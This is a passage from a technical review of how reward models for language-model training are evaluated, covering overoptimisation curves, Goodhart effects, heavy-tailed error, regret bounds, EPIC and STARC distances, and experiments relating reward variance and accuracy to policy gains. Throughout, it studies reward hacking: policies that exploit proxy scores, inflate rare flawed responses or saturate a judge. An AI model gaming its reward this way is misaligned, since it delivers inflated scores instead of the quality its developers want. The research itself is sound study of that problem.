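Wen and colleagues leave accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but the two expressions are equal.

The same assumptions determine how much of a gain in proxy score is real. If a response scores $c$ above the average, its expected true reward is above average by

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = c] = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}\,c$$

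The fraction is the share of a gain in score that reflects a gain in true reward. When the noise in the score varies as much as the true reward, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average in true reward.

| Noise spread relative to reward spread | Pairwise accuracy | Real share of the proxy gain | Share of the available true gain |
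|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The last column compares the policy with one that optimises the true reward, as the normalised drop ratio does. For example, suppose both spreads are 1 and the policy picks the best of 16 responses. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy's standard deviation is 1.41, so the selected response's proxy score is on average 2.50 above the mean. The real share is half, so the gain in true reward is 1.25. Selecting by the true reward would have gained 1.77, so the ratio is 1.25/1.77, or 0.71. In general, this ratio is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which is the square root of the real share.

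Under these assumptions, accuracy determines the ratio of noise to reward, which determines how much best-of-N loses at any N. The true reward never falls as optimisation continues, because a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true reward. At 65% accuracy, the policy still misses 55% of the available gain, with no decline from which the developer could notice the loss. If the true reward does fall, or if two equally accurate reward models give clearly different results, one of the assumptions must be wrong.

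The real share is also a calibration slope, the slope from a regression of true reward on proxy reward. Rescaling the scores changes this slope, so it measures noise only if the two rewards share a scale.

### Similar accuracy, different losses

Wen and colleagues tested the prediction with their ten reward models, using best-of-N with N up to 1,280. When the true reward was the model trained on unflipped labels, optimising the other models caused almost no fall in true reward. When it was the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, nearly every proxy eventually caused a clear fall, though the proxies were similarly accurate. Across all 90 pairs, accuracy was still somewhat predictive, but normally distributed noise can't produce a fall at any level of accuracy.

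They also estimated the real share for each pair and found outliers far from the predicted curve. Scaling may explain some of these. Wen and colleagues normalised the rewards before taking the ratio, and if that gave both rewards the same spread, the model predicts the square root of the real share instead. Scaling can't explain the falls, however.

Accuracy is symmetric, since two reward models agree on the same number of pairs whichever one is treated as the true reward. If the noise were normally distributed, the share of the available gain would also be symmetric, because it would equal a correlation. But the measured drop ratios showed no obvious symmetry, and those from PPO included more extreme values. A metric that only counts agreements can't detect differences that arise when the two models swap roles.

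### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues had measured such falls in 2022. They plotted true reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-N peaks at $d = 2.5$, or about N = 1,400, and a policy at $d = 5$ would be no better than the starting one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

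Normally distributed noise gives the linear term of this curve. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by $\delta$ standard deviations takes a KL divergence of at least $\delta^2/2$, so the largest possible gain is proportional to $d$, the square root of the divergence. The $\beta$ term describes how the curve departs from that straight line.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimisation against them was safer. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the true reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data.

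That last finding seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' results. This may be because Gao and colleagues' proxies all learned from one gold model, so they probably failed in similar ways. A held-out metric may rank reward models well when they share a type of error, but much less well when their errors differ.

Later measurements mostly confirm the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits policies trained directly on preferences, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied systems that choose robot actions instead of text. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing at random, weighted towards high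 scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring action helped only modestly.

Aouad and colleagues measured how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Their theory explains why. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$, the gain is at most

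$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt. The data can only distinguish so many responses, and once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, moving the policy further can't raise this limit. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 25%.

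The pattern held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted sampled responses without training a policy, so it remains open whether the same law describes PPO.

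### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These declines are examples of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018, and Gao and colleagues applied them to reward models:

- Regressional: the proxy is the true reward plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height predicts ability imperfectly, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best.
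- Extremal: optimisation moves responses into a range where the usual relation fails. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not when they run to twenty pages.
- Causal: a feature goes with quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- Adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the reward model.

Regressional error lowers accuracy on ordinary test pairs, so an evaluator can measure it before training the policy. The other three types of error can leave accuracy unchanged. For example, a reward model that always prefers longer answers will do well on test pairs where the longer answer is usually better, and the problem only appears once the policy starts padding its answers.

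Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in their curves mainly to the extremal effect. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial behaviour, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once policies became capable of it.

### Heavy-tailed error

The true reward can fall even when the error is independent of quality, if very large errors are common enough. A response with an extremely high score may be very good with a modest error, or ordinary with a huge one. If the error is normally distributed, the most likely explanation is some of both, so the response is probably still good. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, and quality isn't, then a huge error is the more likely explanation and the score is almost no evidence of quality.

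In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. They calculated the effects of several kinds of independent error. When the error and the goal are both normally distributed, the proxy stays informative for a very long time. When the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the true reward rises to a plateau. If the error instead follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the true reward rises, then falls sharply and ends up no better than with no optimisation.

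One suggested rough rule for thick-tailed errors is that keeping less than a fraction $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ of candidates can do harm, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.99 would then justify keeping the top 14% but not the top 1%. Best-of-16 keeps about 6%, so it would require a correlation of 0.998. The rule is often too pessimistic. In one example, where the goal also followed a power law, harm began only when selection kept about one candidate in four million.

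The worst case occurs when the size of the error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. Optimising the proxy then makes the true reward fall without limit.

Developers hope that a KL penalty will prevent this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that it may not. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses raises its average score by at least about 10, yet its KL divergence is only 0.02, about a tenth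 of the figure for best-of-2. The other 999 in every thousand responses can stay as they were, so the true reward hardly changes.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit.

Measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that real reward models may be closer to this case. When Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, the scores looked approximately normally distributed. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13. This is decent evidence against an easy exploit in one model, but a sample of 16,000 can't rule out errors that occur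 once in a million responses. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error is independent of quality in practice.

### Why low average error does not bound regret

*The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), has the subtitle "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". The following example, which doesn't come from that paper, shows how a reward model with low training error can still produce a policy with high regret.

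Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it gives the top score to a worthless response that the starting policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. A test set of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of not containing that response, and the reward model's measured accuracy would then be 100%. Best-of-54 sampling, which has a KL divergence of about 3 from the starting policy, would return the worthless response to about 0.5% of prompts. But a policy trained with a KL limit of 3 could write it 40% of the time, and a policy trained without a limit could write nothing else. Making the response rarer would lower the test error but would not protect the policy trained without a limit.

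The two methods differ because best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely, while a KL limit allows a rare response to become thousands of times as likely. Regret bounds therefore need to account for how far the policy moves as well as for the average error. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. For a new policy $\pi$, let

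$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which is how many times likelier the new policy makes its own responses, on average. The average error on the new policy's responses is then at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. If the reward model in the example overrates the worthless response by 1 point, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001. For the policy that writes it 40% of the time, $C$ is about 1,600. The bound is 0.40, which is exactly the average error.

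In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used this approach to analyse best-of-N. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret compared with a good policy is at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ now describes the good policy and rewards have a fixed range. As in Sriraman and Block's bound, raising N shrinks one term and increases the other. Huang and colleagues proved that on some problems the loss really does grow as fast as the second term. They also observed the rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy first improved and then worsened as N increased.

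A proposed alternative selection method penalises large increases in a response's probability, which keeps $C$ under control. It achieves the best possible guarantee in this setting and doesn't deteriorate as N grows. Even so, there is a proof that no method can avoid a worst-case loss of about a quarter of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. A developer therefore can't bound the regret from the average error alone, and also needs to know how far the policy will move.

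### EPIC and STARC

Another approach is to measure the distance between the learned and true reward functions before training a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argued in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that testing a trained policy can miss serious errors. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy correctly goes to A, and the error only matters when A becomes unreachable and the policy goes to C instead of B.

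Their distance, EPIC, first removes differences that can't affect the best policy. In a task with many steps, one can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it on leaving, and the additions cancel along the way. (For a reward model that scores whole responses, the closest equivalent is adding a constant to every score for the same prompt.) EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations, and converts it to a distance:

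$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A distance of 0 means that the rewards are perfectly correlated, and 1 means that they are exact opposites. This formula gives distances of 0.53, 0.38 and 0.23 for the three rows of the normal-noise table when applied to the scores for one prompt.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance guarantees a small loss when a policy fully optimises the learned reward. But the bound is proportional to a factor $K$, which is at least as large as the highest ratio of how often an optimal policy takes a step to how often that step appears in the chosen set of situations. Average error has the same problem. A language model has so many possible responses that an optimal policy could make some of them many orders of magnitude more common than they are in that set, and the bound would then be too loose to be useful.

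*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) provides a stronger guarantee. STARC distances also remove differences that average out over the environment's random transitions, then put both rewards on a standard scale. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. If one policy scores higher than another under the learned reward, switching to it can lose at most a constant times the distance, as a fraction of the full range of true reward. For some pair of policies, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. Worst-case regret is therefore low exactly when the STARC distance is small, and any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC has neither bound under this definition of regret.

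Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small simulated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. Estimates were less reliable in a continuous task where a simulated arm reaches for a target. Two rewards that rank all policies identically should have had a distance of 0, but sampling noise raised the estimate to 0.90. The distances still ranked the test rewards in the expected order, with an opposite reward at 1.71.

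Worst-case regret may also be too strict a standard for language models. It covers every possible policy, including policies that write gibberish, so a reward model could have a large STARC distance because of responses that no realistic training run would produce.

Both distances are hard to use in practice because they require a true reward function that can be evaluated on any response. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and suggest training a stand-in on a large amount of human data and measuring distances to that. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward and a reward model is within 0.2 of the stand-in, the reward model is within 0.3 of the true reward. But the 0.1 is itself a distance to the true reward, so it can't be computed from human votes alone.

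## How far scores spread over the policy's own responses

Unlike EPIC and STARC, reward variance doesn't require a true reward, or even labels. An evaluator samples several responses to one prompt from the policy, scores them with the reward model and computes the variance of the scores:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(r(x,y)-\bar{r}(x)\right)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\left[\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

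Here $\bar{r}(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. The second form is half the average squared gap between the scores of two of the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues argue that the size of these gaps, which pairwise accuracy ignores, limits how quickly training can improve a policy.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that only separates sensible answers from gibberish gives high variance for a policy that writes both, and almost none for a policy that always writes sensible answers.

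### Why a flat reward gives the policy little to follow

The simplest policy to analyse has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible response. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, policy-gradient training changes the logit of response $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\left(r(y)-\bar{r}\right)$$

The first factor is how often the policy writes the response, and the second is how far the response scores above the policy's average.

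Suppose a policy writes responses A and B half the time each. If one reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, A's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B's falls at the same rate. If another scores A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, the rate is only 0.005. Both models rank A above B, but training on the second changes the policy 50 times more slowly.

With more responses, the squared length of the gradient is the sum of $\pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar{r})^2$. This can't exceed the reward variance, because no probability is greater than 1. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero. A response with a very high score adds little to the gradient if the policy hardly ever writes it.

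Multiplying all the scores by 50 would fix the two-response example, so comparisons of reward variance only make sense when the scores are on a common scale. Multiplication is less useful when a reward model separates responses well on some prompts and barely at all on others, because it enlarges all the gaps by the same factor. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling did not change the overall pattern of results.

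### Three theorems about learning time

Razin and colleagues' first theorem covers any language model that chooses tokens through a softmax. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \ge c\cdot\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the average is over the training prompts, for the starting policy. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, with or without a KL penalty. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. A small gradient alone would not prove this, since the gradient might grow quickly once training began. The proof shows that higher derivatives are small too, so the policy can't leave the flat region quickly.

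The constant $c$ shrinks with the square of the maximum response length, so the bound gives little idea of how long a real run will take. It is also only a lower bound, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

The second theorem shows that the simple policy with one logit per response can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model. The reward model can rank all the responses correctly but give them scores within an interval of width $1/T$, and the learning time then grows at least in proportion to $T$. Another reward model might score one good response far above the rest and rank the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, but the policy improves within a time proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the good response's initial probability.

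The full theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy levels, so at nearly every level, including high ones, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

The third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose A and B are both good responses. One reward model scores A at 1 and everything else at −1, and another does the same for B. For a policy that writes A 20% of the time and B once in a million responses, the variance is 0.64 under the first reward model and 0.000004 under the second. The policy learns quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. If another policy has these probabilities reversed, it learns quickly from the second reward model instead, even if both policies start with the same average true reward. A leaderboard that gives one ranking for all policies therefore can't be right for both.

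### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The five models differed in the share of prompts with on-policy training pairs, which was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The remaining prompts used the dataset's own responses. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half the prompts, which kept every ranking but removed nearly all the spread on those prompts.

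Each reward model scored ten responses to each of 500 prompts, and its scores were divided by the standard deviation of all 5,000 to put the models on one scale. On this scale, the average reward variance is roughly the share of a model's total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt, rather than from differences between prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
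|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO, using three runs per reward model. The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

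The next table gives each metric's Pearson correlation with the gain in true reward after one epoch, for this experiment and three repeats with a smaller policy. The last column averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of pair.

| Setup | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
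| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

The 0.83 figure is the most striking result but the least typical. It comes from six reward models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The combined measure predicted more consistently, except in the last setup, where the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances, which left little variation to predict from.

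The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy depends heavily on the artificial reward model. Among the five trained reward models, on-policy accuracy and reward variance have a correlation of 0.999, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The artificial model proves that accuracy can fail as a guide, but it is much weaker evidence that this usually happens with reward models someone would actually train.

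The correlations also come from very early training. The software counted epochs by gradient updates, and a full pass over the prompts took two epochs, so after one epoch the policy had seen only half the prompts. Overoptimisation, often called reward hacking, mostly appears later.

The choice of scale also matters. Two reward models with identical gaps within every prompt can have different variances after this rescaling, because Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts. In another repeat with Pythia-1B, Razin and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the average variance within prompts was the same for every reward model at the start of training. The original variance measure then had a correlation of only 0.28 with the gain in true reward.

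### Speed and direction

A short calculation helps to explain why variance and accuracy work better together. Suppose training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, with $\beta$ growing as training continues. For small $\beta$,

$$\text{gain in true reward} \approx \beta\,\rho\,\sigma_{\text{RM}}\,\sigma_r \qquad\qquad \text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\sigma_{\text{RM}}^2$$

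Here $\sigma_{\text{RM}}$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores over the policy's responses, $\sigma_r$ is that of the true reward, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. The spread of the scores determines how fast the policy changes, and the correlation determines how much of that change raises the true reward.

Dividing the gain by the square root of the KL divergence cancels $\sigma_{\text{RM}}$. Reward variance therefore matters when a developer compares policies after the same number of steps, but only the correlation matters when the policies are compared at the same KL divergence. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that policies trained with accurate reward models reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

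The calculation also shows why variance is unreliable as the only metric. Independent noise in the scores raises $\sigma_{\text{RM}}$ and lowers $\rho$ by the same factor, so it increases the variance without increasing the gain.

It doesn't explain everything, though. If errors were normally distributed, an accuracy of 66% would mean a correlation of about 0.48, and multiplying this by a spread of 0.79 gives 0.38. The product for the true reward is 0.51, so the true reward should probably have been the fastest teacher from the start.

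Razin and colleagues also trained six policies with four public reward models. The table gives the gain in true reward, with the best result for each policy in bold.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
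| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varied with the policy, as the third theorem predicts. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was the least accurate of the four and never gave the best true reward.

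On average across the six policies, a developer who always chose the reward model with the highest variance would have lost 22% of the best available gain, compared with 12% for choosing at random and 5% for choosing by RewardBench score. Four candidates are too few to show that RewardBench is a reliable way to choose, but these results are a good reason not to select by variance alone.

### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

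Training can also stall for reasons other than low variance at the start. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives an example in which the true reward is 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for each of three bad ones. In one version, the policy initially writes the best response 5% of the time and the mediocre one 50% of the time, so its average reward is 0. The table applies the logit formula to the true reward and to a faulty reward that scores the mediocre response at −1.

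| Response | Initial probability | Change in logit, true reward | Change in logit, faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad response | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's because the policy writes it more often, and the best response becomes less likely at first. Once the policy writes the mediocre response almost all the time, the scores of its responses barely vary and training stalls. Under the faulty reward, training doesn't stall this way, and the best response becomes more likely from the start.

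Reward variance measured before training would favour the wrong reward here. It is 0.82 for the true reward and 0.19 for the faulty one. But if the policy comes to write the mediocre response 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, the variance under the true reward falls to 0.0004. A developer who relies on reward variance should therefore keep measuring it during training.

The paper proves that the delay grows without limit as the best response's initial probability $p$ shrinks. Learning takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and at most order $p^{-1}$ with the faulty one. But the guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly, less than tripling when $p$ becomes a million times smaller.

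The proof assumes that changing the probability of one response has no direct effect on the logits of others. In a real language model, the probabilities of similar responses tend to rise and fall together. If the mediocre response closely resembles the best one, giving it a low score may prevent the policy from ever finding the best one.

The paper sorts reward errors by their effect on training:

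- Harmful errors include scoring a bad response above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. Giving a middling score to a bad response that the policy often writes can also be harmful, because the policy may stall there.
- Benign errors include wrong scores that are below the policy's average, since those responses generally lose probability anyway. Wrong scores for responses that the policy almost never writes are also benign.
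- Beneficial errors give low scores to mediocre responses that would otherwise attract the policy.

The guarantee that errors on rare responses are benign covers a fixed training time, and how rare a response must be depends exponentially on that time. An error that is harmless in a short run can therefore dominate a longer one, as in the earlier example of a rare, worthless response that training can make common.

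The same reasoning applies to partial credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, the policy sometimes learned only that constraint with partial credit, but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When both were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Partial credit has an advantage when the policy almost never meets both constraints, because an all-or-nothing reward then gives it almost nothing to learn from.

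### Harm-aware accuracy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes harm-aware accuracy, which forgives ranking errors that are unlikely to affect training. For a preferred response $y^+$ and rejected responses $y_1^-,\ldots,y_K^-$, a reward model passes if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\left\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar{r}(x)\right\}$$

where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, estimated from ten sampled responses. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the reward model passes.

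Suppose a reward model gives the policy's responses an average score of 2.0, the preferred response 0.5, and the rejected one 1.2. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because the rejected response scores below average and training should make it less likely. If the rejected response scored 2.5, it would be an error under both metrics.

The metric can pass flawed reward models. If the preferred response in the first case were excellent, its low score would teach the policy to avoid it, yet the reward model would still pass. When test pairs come from a language model much weaker than the policy, most of their scores may fall below the average, in which case almost any reward model passes.

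To test the metric, the researchers trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. ArmoRM again supplied the true reward. For each policy, they measured the Spearman correlation between each metric and the gain in true reward, and calculated selection regret as a percentage of the best gain.

Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation and lower regret than ordinary accuracy. The improvement also appeared with another prompt dataset, another true reward, and a GPT model judging the policies. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

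Even so, every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so even the best result for a single policy could be due to chance. The consistent direction of the improvement is more persuasive than any one correlation. The paper concludes that reliable evaluation may require more than adjusting ranking accuracy, partly because rankings reveal little about the size of reward differences.

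The choice of test prompts mattered too. When the researchers computed the metrics on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, the correlations were negative and regret was high, probably because RewardBench 2's prompts and responses differ too much from those in training. A disagreement about what counts as a good response can't explain the difference, because the researchers had relabelled RewardBench 2 with the same true reward.

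### A larger judge with nearly constant scores

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between test accuracy and policy quality. Their reward comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A judge estimates the probability that a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these probabilities.

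Most of the judges were probes, small linear classifiers that use the internal activations of a frozen language model. They were trained and tested on labels from GPT-4o. One other judge wrote a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion.

Xie and colleagues used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts. GPT-4o then graded the policies on 100 held-out questions. Before training, the policy scored 0.232. In the table, macro-F1 measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels, giving equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The last column shows the average standard deviation of the rewards for four responses to the same prompt.

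| Judge | Macro-F1 on a fixed test | Trained policy's score | Spread within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | not reported |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.032 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | not reported |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.0005 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.102 |

The 8B probe had the highest test score but trained the worst policy. It gave almost the same reward to all four responses. Xie and colleagues suggest this left GRPO with little to learn from. But spread alone can't explain the ranking, because the written verdicts had the widest spread and trained a worse policy than the 1.7B probe.

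The evidence for their explanation is thin. They ran each judge once and measured the spread on only eight prompts per judge, after 800 training steps, when the 8B probe's average reward had reached 1.000. By then the policy may have learned to write responses that this probe scored too highly, in which case the constant scores were a result of the failure and not its cause. GPT-4o gave a score of 0 to one of this policy's responses, which repeated formatting text from the chat template.

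Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would stretch gaps of 0.0005 to the same size as gaps of 0.032. If Xie and colleagues used that version, the 8B probe's problem was probably that its updates were based on meaningless differences between near-perfect scores, not that the updates were small.

Using probabilities as rewards makes this kind of saturation more likely. Log-odds of 5 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997, so a difference of 3 in log-odds becomes a difference of less than 0.01 in reward. Using the log-odds directly would preserve the difference, but also any overconfidence. Measuring the spread on the starting policy's responses would show whether the 8B probe's scores were nearly constant before training began.

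## Studies that compared metrics with the policies trained afterwards

Researchers test a metric directly by training policies with several reward models and checking whether the reward models that scored best on the metric produced the best policies. Several such comparisons appeared in late 2024. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to give relevant, factual and complete answers to questions. Moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones.

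A less accurate reward model can train a policy faster if it spreads its scores more widely over the policy's responses, so the result is less paradoxical than the paper's title suggests. The result also comes from only one dataset and one type of reward model. In later comparisons, accuracy predicts the policy's behavior better, especially for best-of-N, but most of these comparisons are so small that one or two reward models determine the outcome.

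### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

In these comparisons, only Frick and colleagues had people judge the policies. They trained nine policies with DPO and put them on Chatbot Arena.

On their human-preference test, the researchers measured each reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of responses, and how closely its overall ranking of the test's 20 language models matched the voters' ranking. Their Brier score also applies to the overall ranking. It penalises misplaced confidence about which of two language models is better, so it does not assess the probabilities for individual pairs of responses.

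| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Agreement with ranking of language models (Spearman) | Brier score for that ranking | Policy's Arena Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 0.11 | 1176 |
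| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1172 |

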